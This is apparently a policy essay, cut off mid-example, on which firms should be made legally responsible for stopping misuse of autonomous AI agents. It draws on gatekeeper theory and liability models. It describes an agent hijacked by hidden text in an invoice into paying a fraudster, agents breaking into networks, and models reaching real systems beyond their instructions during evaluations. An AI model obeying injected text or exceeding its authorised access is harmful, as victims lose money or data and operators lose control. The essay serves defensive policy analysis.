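# Which intermediaries should be made gatekeepers against misuse by autonomous AI agents

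## What a misused AI agent needs from other firms

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and accounts, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent asked to restock an office kitchen can search for suppliers, compare prices, open an account with one, place the order and pay. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it to work. Businesses now use agents for work such as writing software, and criminals use them for fraud and breaking into computer networks.

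An AI agent can do very little without other firms. It needs a model, a machine to run on, and usually some accounts and a way to pay or be paid. A firm whose service an agent uses is an intermediary. When an agent does harm, the law can pursue only the primary wrongdoer, meaning whoever commits or directs the misuse, or it can also make some intermediaries gatekeepers, responsible for preventing other people's wrongdoing by withholding their services. Banks have had this role against money laundering for decades. The idea appeals most where the wrongdoer is hard to reach and the intermediary is well placed to step in.

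"Gatekeeper" has two other meanings in technology law. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), explains that a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act is a large platform with enough economic power to control how businesses reach their customers, and that its duties exist to protect competition. Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* applies the term to auditors, law firms and other bodies that help companies validate their compliance with AI regulation. A large app store could be a gatekeeper both under the Digital Markets Act and against misuse. The two roles would conflict, because competition law pushes the store to admit more businesses, while a duty against misuse would have it exclude some.

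### Three kinds of misuse

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of how the EU's AI Act handles agents, treats unreliable performance and malicious misuse as separate problems. Its opening example shows how easily the two can overlap. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude manage a small office vending machine, and the agent lost money, partly through its own bad pricing and partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. It helps lawmakers choosing gatekeepers to sort cases into three kinds, according to who is at fault.

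In directed misuse, the operator tells the agent to do wrong. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites a CrowdStrike analyst's account of an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker picked the target and asked the agent for a way in, with almost no further guidance. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found a weakness and exploited it.

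In a hijacking, an outsider takes over an honest operator's agent. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, gives a hypothetical example. A very small business lets an agent settle its routine invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use different bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster without the owner clicking on or approving anything.

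In the remaining kind of case, the agent exceeds its instructions and nobody intends the harm. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

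Gatekeeping suits directed misuse best, because the customer the intermediary refuses is the wrongdoer. It works only partly against hijacking. The business in the invoice example is a victim, and cutting off its model or its bank account would only make things worse. But the fraudster needs an account to receive the money, and the bank that holds that account deals directly with a wrongdoer. Model developers can also make their agents harder to deceive, though that is closer to product safety than to gatekeeping. When an agent exceeds its instructions, there is no wrongdoer for an intermediary to turn away, so the law has to focus mainly on whether the developer and the operator took enough care.

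The three cases can look identical from outside. A cloud host that notices one of its machines attacking a hospital can't tell whether the customer ordered the attack, lost control of the agent or doesn't know that anything is wrong. A legal duty on gatekeepers to check who their customers are helps almost only against directed misuse, while a duty to interrupt harmful activity once it is visible can help in all three cases.

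### The supply chain, step by step

Published maps of the AI supply chain differ in scope. Gardhouse and colleagues follow the AI Act in dividing obligations among model providers, system providers (who build a product around a model) and deployers (who put it to use), with no separate category for payment firms or cloud hosts. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists seven stages: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, "complementary and enabling platforms", and end users. Chip makers and data suppliers don't matter here, because they have done their part long before a particular agent starts work and have no continuing service to withdraw. That leaves four kinds of supplier whose services an agent may use during the misuse.

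A misused AI agent first needs a model. Its operator can rent one from a model API provider, a firm that runs an AI model on its own or rented machines and sells access to it over the internet. The agent then sends the provider a request each time it has to decide what to do next, so the provider can see much of the agent's work. An operator can avoid the provider by downloading an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can run without the developer's involvement) or by buying access from an illicit reseller. The model runs inside a program called a harness, which, as Johnson explains, guides the model's actions, manages its memory and determines when a human has to step in. A good harness can make even an older, freely available model a capable hacking tool.

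An agent's harness needs a machine to run on, which an operator can rent from a cloud host by the hour or the month. The operator may rent another to publish a website. The host will generally see less of the agent's reasoning than a model API provider does, but it has a record of which customer was using which machine, and when. Outsiders lack this record. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) cautions that internet addresses on cloud platforms may change hands, so an address involved in an attack one week may belong to a harmless service later. Someone who blocks the address from outside therefore risks blocking the wrong party.

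Depending on its task, an agent may also need an email address, a web address, a bank account or an account with a firm that processes cards. The operator's payments for the model and the server look like anyone else's. In a fraud, the victims also pay the operator, and a payment firm has to accept the operator as a merchant, process the cards and hand over the proceeds. The victims' payments are much more revealing, because complaints and refund requests follow them.

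A scheme needs distribution to reach people. Search engines, social networks and advertising services put a website or message in front of potential victims, while app stores and extension marketplaces deliver software, including agents and their add-ons. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, found that two-thirds of authorised push payment scams, in which the victim is tricked into making a bank transfer, begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). Banks bear much of the cost of these scams, so they have a reason to blame technology firms, but the finding suggests that payment is often the last step of a fraud that began elsewhere. AI assistants are now a distribution channel too. RUSI describes what happened after Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer, went into administration in January 2026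 and its website closed. Fraudsters built copies of the site to catch shoppers still looking for it, and in June a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of the copies in its answers to shopping queries.

### Two cases: the fake shop and the break-in

Two cases show how much depends on the kind of wrongdoing. Both are directed misuse.

In the fake-shop case, an operator has an agent set up online shops that look genuine, attract customers, take card payments and deliver nothing. The Russell & Bromley copies are a real example of this sort of fraud, although RUSI does not report that an agent built them. In the intrusion case, an operator has an agent search company networks for weaknesses, break in and copy data. The operator may sell the data later, but the break-in itself needs no payment service.

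| Supplier | Fake-shop case | Intrusion case |
|---|---|---|
| Model API provider | Supplies the model that writes the shop's pages and answers its customers, unless the operator runs an open-weight model | Supplies the model that plans and carries out the break-in, unless the operator runs an open-weight model |
| Cloud host | Hosts the shops and perhaps the agent | Hosts the agent, unless the operator uses other machines |
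| Payment firm | Processes victims' cards and pays out the proceeds | No role beyond the operator's ordinary bills |
| Distribution channel | Brings shoppers to the site | No role |

The fake shop depends on all four kinds of supplier, and depends heavily on two of them. It earns nothing without shoppers or a way to charge them, however good the model is. Lawmakers can therefore choose which suppliers to make gatekeepers, and if one supplier misses the fraud, another may still catch it.

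The intrusion case has far fewer potential gatekeepers. Only the model API provider and the cloud host are usefully involved, and a determined operator can do without either. Beyond them, only the target is well placed to stop the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, holds that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks of this kind it has seen. A duty on gatekeepers against intrusion therefore has to be worth its cost compared with getting organisations to fix known weaknesses. Shoppers facing a convincing fake site don't really have that alternative.

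### How large the problem is

Officials are confident that attackers are using agents, but they have published almost no counts of how often. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, posted on 24 November 2026, is the clearest statement about agents specifically. It reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are harnesses that security professionals originally wrote to test their clients' defences. Johnson's account of the post adds that attackers pair these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold model access, which affects how much a duty on model API providers could achieve.

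The NCSC gave no number of attacks, and its claim is narrower than the headlines suggest. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's view that none of the weaknesses is new and that the tools give a typical attacker no new capability. They make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The activity is easy to detect for now, though the agency warned that later frameworks may be stealthier. The rise seems to have become visible only recently. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, at the launch of the NCSC's annual review on 3 November, officials expected an unprecedented increase in incidents but had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The two statements can both be right, since one concerns AI-assisted attacks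 and the other concerns exploitation in general.

American agencies describe a similar pattern, also without figures. The FBI said in its notice of 5 December that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October and had used agents for several phases of an intrusion. It named neither victims nor perpetrators (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

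Japan does have counts, because companies there must report breaches of personal data to a national commission. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 830 reports of unauthorised access for the first 16 days of October 2026. The total since April was 2,094, against 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily rate rose roughly fivefold between September and early October.

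It is unclear how much of that rise is due to agents. *Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI tools, and the commission's figures do not separate those that did. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said AI may have been used to choose targets and break in. Reports can outnumber attacks, because a single attack on a cloud provider can affect many client companies, each of which may file its own report. But the data leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number of breaches could be higher. The widely quoted total of 260 million people affected, about twice Japan's population, counts many people more than once.

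Fraud statistics are better at recording the use of AI, but mostly of AI other than autonomous agents. The City of London Police, who run the UK's Report Fraud service, counted 956 reports in the 2025–26 financial year in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. (RUSI quotes a rise of 370 per cent from the full assessment; the police announcement gives 395 per cent, which fits the two counts.) The largest group were investment frauds, where victims typically described fake videos of celebrities recommending an investment, which can be made without an agent. The count also depends on what victims noticed, and a shopper who loses £80 to a fake shop can't tell whether a person or an agent built it. Some of the increase may also reflect greater public awareness of AI.

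iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. That is about 4 per cent of the $21 billion in total losses that Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives for the year. The FBI thinks the AI share may be understated. Neither the British nor the American count isolates agents, and both end before the autumn of 2026, when reports of agent-driven intrusions multiplied.

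The international police organisation INTERPOL put worldwide losses from financial fraud at $442 billion in 2025, as the business news site Zawya reported. This is the largest figure in circulation but the least informative about agents, because it covers fraud from every cause. INTERPOL warned in the same assessment that agents can plan and carry out entire fraud campaigns on their own. That warning describes what agents can do, and nobody has yet published a reliable estimate of how much of the $442 billion involved an agent.

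## When the law should enlist a third party

Governments normally deal with wrongdoing by punishing the wrongdoer. If an operator expects the penalty for running fake shops to outweigh the takings, it won't open them, and no other firm has to do anything. This is usually the cheapest form of prevention, because operators know their own intentions and the state spends money only on the cases it pursues. A gatekeeper doesn't know which customers mean harm, so it has to examine all of them to find the few who do.

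Deterrence weakens quickly when offenders are hard to catch. Suppose a fraudster expects to make £10,000 and sees a 2 per cent chance of conviction. The fine would have to exceed £500,000 for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain, and few fraudsters have that much. Lawyers call people judgment-proof when nobody can make them pay for the harm they cause, because they are poor, unknown or out of reach, and raising the fine has no effect on them. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) credits Shavell with the first rigorous analysis of the problem, in 1986. People with few assets engage in risky activities too often and take too little care, because somebody else bears much of the loss.

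Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if the police can identify and arrest them. That is often impossible when attackers work from abroad under false names. Agents may make the problem worse, because an operator can use them to run a fraud that once needed many staff, all of them potential witnesses.

### Who answers for an agent's acts today

Courts can't fine or imprison an agent, so responsibility has to fall on a person or a firm. An operator who directs an agent to commit a crime is guilty in the same way as someone who commits it with any other tool. The law is much less settled on when the firm that supplies the agent is also responsible.

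*Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) is an early appellate ruling on this question from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent. When a user asks the agent to find a product on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

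The appeals court lifted the injunction on 4 August. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the agent is "a tool, not a person", and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable as accomplices to Perplexity's access. In September it rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

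The Ninth Circuit's holding covers only the meaning of "access" in the hacking statute and its Californian counterpart, on the facts of this case. It does not establish a general rule that users are responsible for their agents and suppliers are not. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil claims for harm), and whether a supplier with more control over its agent might itself be gaining access. The case also involved honest shoppers, so the judges had no reason to consider what a supplier owes to the victims of a malicious user.

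Commentators expect more litigation over where the line falls. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but thinks Perplexity may still face other claims. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up tickets. The facts are murky, but as Goldman reads them, the brokers ran the software themselves, while RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to help them avoid blocks. He argues that a supplier who helps enough may become the legally responsible actor, though nobody yet knows how much help that takes.

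If, under the ruling, the user is the one who acts, the person legally responsible for a malicious agent is often someone the police can't find. Existing law on complicity may not make suppliers liable instead. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), cited in *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025), the US Supreme Court found that social media companies had not aided and abetted the terrorist group ISIS through algorithms that matched content to users. A lawmaker who wants suppliers to stop misuse will therefore usually have to create a duty to do so. The supplier would then be liable for failing to prevent the act, so no one would have to decide whether the supplier "did" it.

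### Kraakman's four conditions

The standard test for creating such a duty is forty years old. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, was writing mainly about accountants, lawyers and others whose help a corporate wrongdoer needs. Gatekeepers in his sense disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, whereas whistleblowers report it to somebody else. Kraakman saw gatekeeping as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers directly, and set four conditions for it to succeed:

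1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
2. Private incentives to prevent it are missing or too weak.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

The condition on penalties includes the word "practicable" because gatekeeping should be compared with the enforcement a government can actually afford, even if ten times as many detectives could in theory deter more fraud. The misconduct also has to be serious because gatekeeping burdens every customer, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong. Anonymous intrusions from abroad easily meet this condition. An agent that exceeds its instructions while working for a large, insured company generally doesn't, since the victim can sue the company. Between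 these extremes, it is difficult to compare gatekeeper liability with direct liability, and Tuch doubts in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) that anyone can prove gatekeeper liability superior to the satisfaction of a wary policymaker.

Private incentives are sometimes strong enough that the law doesn't need to add a duty. A payment firm that has to refund defrauded shoppers already loses money on fake shops, and an advertising service that shows too many ads for them may lose its audience. But intermediaries also earn fees from wrongdoers. Spier and Van Loo argue that American courts and legislatures have been too ready to assume that market pressure makes platforms police bad actors. Their case for liability is strongest where the victims are bystanders outside the platform's network, because the platform has no financial incentive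 to avoid harming them. A hospital whose records an attacker copies may never have bought anything from the company whose model planned the break-in, in which case it can't punish that company by taking its business elsewhere. Bad publicity might still push the company to act, but only if outsiders learn which model the attacker used.

Kraakman's reliability condition is the hardest to meet for AI misuse. Gatekeeping would meet it if every wrongdoer had to go through one of a few honest gatekeepers. In practice, a wrongdoer can look for a careless supplier, bribe a dishonest one or find a substitute for the service. An open-weight model is one such substitute, and commercial providers cannot keep an operator from using one, however diligent they are. Gatekeeping therefore works better when a few suppliers dominate the market, at least where the law covers all the important ones.

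The condition on cost covers the gatekeeper's spending on staff and software. It also covers lost sales, days customers spend waiting for approval, and honest businesses' accounts closed by mistake. A liable intermediary may give these losses too little weight because, as the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani has argued, it pays for the harm its customers do but doesn't collect the full value of their lawful activity.

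### Bouncers and chaperones

Kraakman also distinguished two kinds of gatekeeper. A "bouncer" screens people at entry and turns away those who shouldn't come in, as a shop assistant does by asking for proof of age before selling alcohol. A "chaperone" watches over a continuing relationship and steps in when something goes wrong, as an auditor does with a company whose books it examines every year.

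Bouncers have an easy job because they check a few facts once. They work when those facts are good evidence of what the person will do. A shop assistant selling an age-restricted product needs to know only the customer's age, but a cloud host learns very little from an operator's passport about whether the operator plans to attack a hospital next month. An entry check also fails against a criminal with stolen documents, and against an outsider who hijacks an honest customer's agent after the customer has passed.

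Chaperones learn much more because they see what the customer does. They also cost more, intrude more on the customer and may hesitate to confront a lucrative client. An auditor, for example, can lose a major account by refusing to sign. Automated monitoring lowers the cost of watching thousands of customers, but somebody still has to decide what to do about the cases it flags.

Agents strengthen the argument for chaperones. A single agent may work for hours through steps that each look innocent, and the purpose becomes clear only from the sequence. Security professionals, for example, also look up a company's staff, test its login page and write scripts. Entry checks remain useful as support because they make it harder for a customer the chaperone has expelled to return under another name. They also help direct deterrence by giving the police someone to look for.

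Many intermediaries can play both roles. A payment firm can vet a merchant before opening an account and then watch for a surge of complaints. A law that requires a firm only to "know its customers" leaves unclear how much monitoring it must do after the account is open.

### Choosing among intermediaries

Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner applied this reasoning to the internet in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (2006), arguing that internet service providers should bear some liability for the viruses and worms that spread from their subscribers' computers. People who write malicious code are usually beyond the law's effective reach, while a provider can notice suspicious traffic and disconnect the machine that sends it. A provider that had to pay for the damage would also charge more for risky connections, and customers would buy fewer of them.

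Lichtman and Posner took two objections seriously. Subscribers might stop protecting their own computers if the provider paid for infections, and providers might drop customers who weren't worth the risk. They thought both objections were reasons to design the rule carefully, but that neither justified complete immunity.

Like the operator of a hijacked agent, the owner of an infected computer is usually a victim. The internet provider can interrupt the harm without deciding whether the subscriber is to blame. The two cases differ in how easily the customer can leave. A household may have only one or two internet providers to choose from, whereas an operator can often switch an agent to a different model in minutes.

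In *The Promise of Internet Intermediary Liability* (2005), Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley argued for choosing the intermediary that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, known as the least-cost avoider, even if it has done nothing wrong. They objected to choosing intermediaries by blameworthiness because that tends to excuse any firm that passively provides a service. In their example of illegal internet gambling, the websites were often abroad, but the gamblers paid through domestic financial firms, which made those firms a more practical target than the sites.

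A California court reasoned similarly about a defective product in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021). An overseas seller had shipped a hoverboard directly to a customer who bought it on Amazon, and it caused harm. Hua and Spier recount that the court held Amazon strictly liable, meaning liable no matter how much care it had taken, partly because it was well situated to take cost-effective precautions. The court didn't need to find that Amazon had made or handled the hoverboard.

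The least-cost avoider may differ from one harm to another. A payment firm is a strong candidate in the fake-shop case but can't help in the intrusion case. There, the least-cost avoider may be the target itself, which a search limited to intermediaries would miss.

### How much liability: a worked model

Kraakman's conditions help decide whether to create a gatekeeper, but not how much it should pay when it fails. Hua and Spier address that question with a formal model in which a platform connects firms with users and charges the firms for each interaction. Some firms are harmful and the rest are safe. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction, but they are also more likely to hurt the user. The expected harm is greater than the gain, so society would be better off without them.

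The platform can't tell the two types apart when they arrive. It can raise its price to try to deter harmful firms, or pay for audits that detect and block some of them. In the basic version, users are effectively bystanders. They join for free and don't consent to each interaction, much as people on a social network don't choose which ads they see.

With slightly simplified symbols, the platform's profit when both types of firm join is:

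Profit = (1 − e) × λ × (p − h × w) + (1 − λ) × (p − s × w) − c(e)

Here λ is the share of firms that are harmful, and e is the share of harmful firms that auditing catches. The price per interaction is p, and w is the damages the platform must pay when a user suffers harm. The probability of harm is h for a harmful firm and s for a safe one. Auditing costs c(e), which rises ever more steeply as the platform catches a larger share of harmful firms.

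The platform's incentive to audit depends on p − h × w, its profit on a harmful firm that it fails to catch. If w is zero, that profit is the full p. Auditing would then cost money and reduce revenue, so the platform does none.

This example of the model uses invented numbers. Each instance of harm costs the user 100, and one firm in ten is harmful. A harmful firm gains 50 from each interaction but causes harm in 80 per cent of them, so an interaction leaves society 30 worse off on average. A safe firm gains 29 from each interaction and causes harm in 10 per cent of them, so an interaction leaves society 19 better off on average.

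If courts can make firms pay in full, a harmful firm expects to pay 80 in damages to gain 50. It never joins, and platform liability is unnecessary. This is the formal version of the point that punishing the wrongdoer is enough when it works. The outcome changes as firms become harder to reach:

| What a firm pays per instance of harm | If the platform is not liable | What platform liability adds |
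|---|---|---|
| 40 | It charges 25, the most a safe firm will pay. A harmful firm would pay only 18, so it stays away | Nothing |
| 32 | It charges 24.40 and admits both types, because keeping the harmful firms is more profitable | Damages above about 15 lead it to charge 25.80, which harmful firms won't pay |
| 0 | It charges 29, admits both types and does no auditing | Damages above about 36 lead it to audit |

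The price screens out harmful firms only when they have to pay enough for the harm they cause. If they pay less than 30 per instance of harm in this example, they value the platform more than safe firms do, and any price high enough to deter them would drive out the safe firms first. Misuse of AI agents will often be like the bottom row, because an anonymous operator expects to pay nothing. Charging more for a model or a server would then do little to stop serious criminals and would burden everyone else, so the liability has to work through auditing rather than price.

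The bottom row also shows why token penalties can fail completely. As long as damages stay below about 36, the platform still makes money on each harmful firm after paying them, so it has no reason to look for such firms.

The model's most surprising result is that the best level of platform liability can be lower than the residual harm, meaning the part of the harm that the firms themselves don't pay for. With firms that pay nothing, the residual harm is the full 100. If the platform had to pay all of it, each uncaught harmful firm would cost it 80 in expected damages and bring in 29, for a loss of 51. But society loses only 30, so the platform would spend too much on auditing. Hua and Spier's formula for the best level, in the same simplified symbols, is:

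Best w = d − f − (1 − s/h) × (t − f)

Here d is the harm, f is the amount a firm pays, and t is the level of firm liability at which both types of firm value the platform equally, which is 30 in this case. The result is 73.75. At that level the platform loses 30 on each harmful firm it misses, so its incentive matches society's.

The gap between 51 and 30 comes from the 21 that a harmful firm keeps after paying the platform's price. The platform ignores this gain, but Hua and Spier count it as part of social welfare. Counting it makes sense for a careless manufacturer whose cheap product has some real value, but is much harder to accept for a fraudster whose gain is the victim's money. If a lawmaker gives the 21 no weight, this particular reason for stopping short of full liability disappears, and the best level in the example returns to 100. The result therefore suits risky but lawful businesses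 better than fake shops and intrusions.

Full liability could still be a mistake for reasons outside the basic model. In that model, auditing never blocks a safe firm by accident, and there is only one platform, so a blocked firm has nowhere else to go. Hua and Spier discuss false positives and competition between platforms as extensions, but both are central for a regulator dealing with agents.

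A second version of the model covers retail platforms, where users choose whether to buy. If buyers can observe how carefully the platform audits and they take all of the potential harm into account, they will pay less on a careless platform. The platform then has a reason to audit even without liability, and imposing liability may even reduce welfare. Liability becomes useful again if buyers can't see the auditing, underestimate the danger, or don't bear all of the harm themselves. A shopper who reaches a fake shop through an advertisement has made a choice, but probably knows nothing about how the advertising service vets its customers. Both this case and the intrusion case can justify liability, but the intrusion case is clearer because the hospital made no choice at all.

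### Four questions for each candidate

Two of Kraakman's conditions, on penalties and private incentives, depend largely on the harm, so a lawmaker can settle them before considering any particular supplier. The other two depend on the intermediary being considered. Together with the work on internet intermediaries, they suggest four practical questions about a model API provider, cloud host, payment firm or app store.

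A useful gatekeeper gets evidence of what a customer is trying to do early enough to act on it. Even a firm with a lot of data may not meet this test, because the records that would prove a fraud may arrive only after the victims have paid, or because privacy law or encryption may keep the firm from looking. What a firm can see determines whether it can be a chaperone, which monitors customers throughout the relationship, or only a bouncer, which turns them away at the start.

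A third party is more useful as a gatekeeper when the wrongdoing depends on its service. A fake shop stops earning at once if it loses its card processing, but losing its email provider is only an inconvenience. Speed also matters. A gatekeeper that reviews alerts the next morning would have been too late to prevent the ninety-minute break-in at the Argentine healthcare organisation.

A wrongdoer turned away by one supplier may move to another, which economists and criminologists call displacement. The law can extend the duty to the whole industry if the next supplier is a similar firm in the same country, but it can't easily cover an open-weight model that the wrongdoer runs on their own computer. A duty can still be worthwhile despite displacement, since the alternative may be slower, more expensive or less capable, and some offenders will give up. But a regulator should count only the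 harm that the duty prevents overall, because a firm can close many accounts while the same people carry on elsewhere.

The harm to innocent customers depends on how often the gatekeeper makes mistakes and how badly each mistake hurts. If a model provider closes a developer's account by mistake, the developer may lose an afternoon switching to another provider. A small business that loses its only means of taking cards may fail within a month. The most effective gatekeepers are often the ones whose errors do the most damage, because a service that criminals can't replace is usually one that honest customers can't replace either.

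## Choosing a liability rule that does not block too much

A gatekeeper is usually liable for serving customers who go on to do harm, but not for turning away customers who would have done none. If AI firms were liable for misuse, a hospital could sue the firm that supplied its attacker's model, while a security consultant whose account the same firm closed by mistake would generally get nothing. Economists call the resulting loss of lawful, valuable activity over-deterrence, and its extent depends heavily on the liability rule.

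### Why a liable intermediary refuses too many customers

Economists have traditionally favoured strict liability for whoever causes the harm. A factory that pays for every injury its products cause, and receives the revenue from selling them, has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents. Courts only have to measure the harm, not work out how careful the factory should have been, which the factory usually knows better than they do.

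*Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) explains that this reasoning fails for intermediaries because they collect little of the value of their customers' activity. In 2002, for example, Earthlink charged about $20 a month to host a website, however much the site was worth to its owner. Under strict liability, closing a suspicious site would have cost Earthlink $20 a month and might have saved it a large damages award.

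Hamdani illustrates the point with a website that displays photographs. Each photograph is worth 200 to the site's owner. One in ten infringes copyright, and each infringing photograph does harm of 1,000. The owner can use either of two filters, each costing 20 per photograph. A careful filter removes half of the infringing photographs and no lawful ones, while an aggressive filter removes 60 per cent of the infringing photographs and 10 per cent of the lawful ones.

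An owner who runs the site on their own computer and pays for any infringement will choose the careful filter, because it leaves a net value of 120 per photograph, against 110 for the aggressive one. A host that charges a fixed fee will choose the aggressive filter. It pays for the filter and the damages, which total 70 with the careful filter and 60 with the aggressive one, but loses nothing when the filter removes a lawful photograph.

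Yale University faced a similar choice in April 2000, when the band Metallica sued it because students were using its network to copy music through Napster, a file-sharing service. Yale promptly blocked Napster. The loss fell on the students, who could no longer use the service there even for lawful purposes.

### Hamdani's three remedies

The simplest way to reduce overblocking is to keep strict liability but lower the damages. Hamdani thinks this works only if the intermediary loses money each time it removes something, as an auction site does when it takes a percentage of every sale. A host that charges a fixed fee loses nothing by deleting one more doubtful photograph, at least until customers start to leave, so even a small penalty is enough reason to delete it.

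If the host instead earns 10 per cent of the site's revenue, Hamdani calculates that a penalty of up to 200, a fifth of the harm, will lead it to choose the careful filter. But this calculation compares only the two filters and leaves out the option of having none. At a penalty of 200, the host would break even on each photograph with no filter and lose 11 with the careful one. Lower damages make the host less eager to delete but also less willing to pay for checks, because the filter still costs the full 20.

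Lawmakers can also regulate how an intermediary deals with its customers, for example by requiring it to tell them as soon as it removes something. Customers often don't know what has been blocked or why. Microsoft's Hotmail service blocked some outgoing messages for months before users discovered that this was deliberate. Notice helps most when one customer has a lot at stake and can prove the facts, perhaps by producing a licence for a photograph. It helps less when an internet provider blocks a whole site, because each of the thousands of people affected loses too little to argue about it. Notice has a further drawback in cases of AI misuse, because a criminal who quickly gets an explanation also learns what to change next time.

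Hamdani's remaining remedy lets the state decide how much monitoring is enough. A regulator can set the standard in advance, or a court can set it afterwards under a negligence rule, which makes a firm liable only if its care fell below a required standard. A firm that meets the standard pays nothing, so it has no reason to monitor further. The remedy works when officials can judge the right level better than an intermediary with skewed incentives, even if they don't get it exactly right. With regulation, firms know in advance what is required, but the rules may be obsolete within a year if the technology is moving quickly. Courts can adapt, but firms then have to guess what a future judge will require, so they tend to remove too much.

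### Allow, refuse or investigate

Hamdani's host chooses a filter for everything it carries. In practice, an intermediary can also investigate a particular customer before deciding. James Grimmelmann and Pengfei Zhang include this option in an economic model published in Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *From the DMCA to the DSA* (2023). Their model covers platforms that host users' content, but the same reasoning applies to a firm that supplies accounts.

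In the model, every item is either harmful or harmless, and the platform knows only the probability λ that it is harmful. The platform can allow the item, block it, or pay c to find out for certain whether it is harmful. An item earns the platform p and brings society a larger benefit, s. If it is harmful, it also does harm h to somebody else.

Investigating makes sense only if the answer could change the decision. If an item is very unlikely to be harmful, it is cheaper to allow it and accept the small risk. If it is almost certainly harmful, it is cheaper to block it. From society's point of view, the platform should investigate when λ falls between two limits:

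c / (h − s) < λ < 1 − c / s

At the lower limit, the cost of an investigation equals the harm it is likely to prevent. At the upper limit, the cost equals the value of the harmless items that the investigation saves from being blocked. The range widens as investigation gets cheaper and disappears if it becomes too expensive.

A strictly liable platform makes the same calculation with its own revenue, p, in place of society's benefit, s. Because p is smaller, both limits fall. The platform investigates some items that it should allow, and blocks some that it should investigate. Grimmelmann and Zhang prove that strict liability always leads to too much blocking under their assumptions. Their result depends on assuming both that other people benefit from the content in ways the platform can't charge for and that telling harmful items from harmless ones is costly. If either assumption were false,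 strict liability would work well.

A platform with no liability never investigates. It keeps everything that makes money, harmful or not, and drops the rest. That can mean too little blocking, or too much if some valuable content earns the platform nothing.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model API provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are harmful. Its automated detector catches 95 per cent of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

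A screening system can sound accurate even when most of the accounts it flags are innocent. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 accounts are harmful, and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 innocent accounts, which is 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged accounts, or 0.94 per cent, are harmful. This happens because the base rate, the share of wrongdoers among all customers, is so low that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

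Suppose a harmful account does $50,000 of harm and has no lawful value. An innocent account is worth $2,000 to society, including the $100 margin the provider earns on every account, harmful or innocent. An investigation costs $150 and always correctly determines whether an account is harmful.

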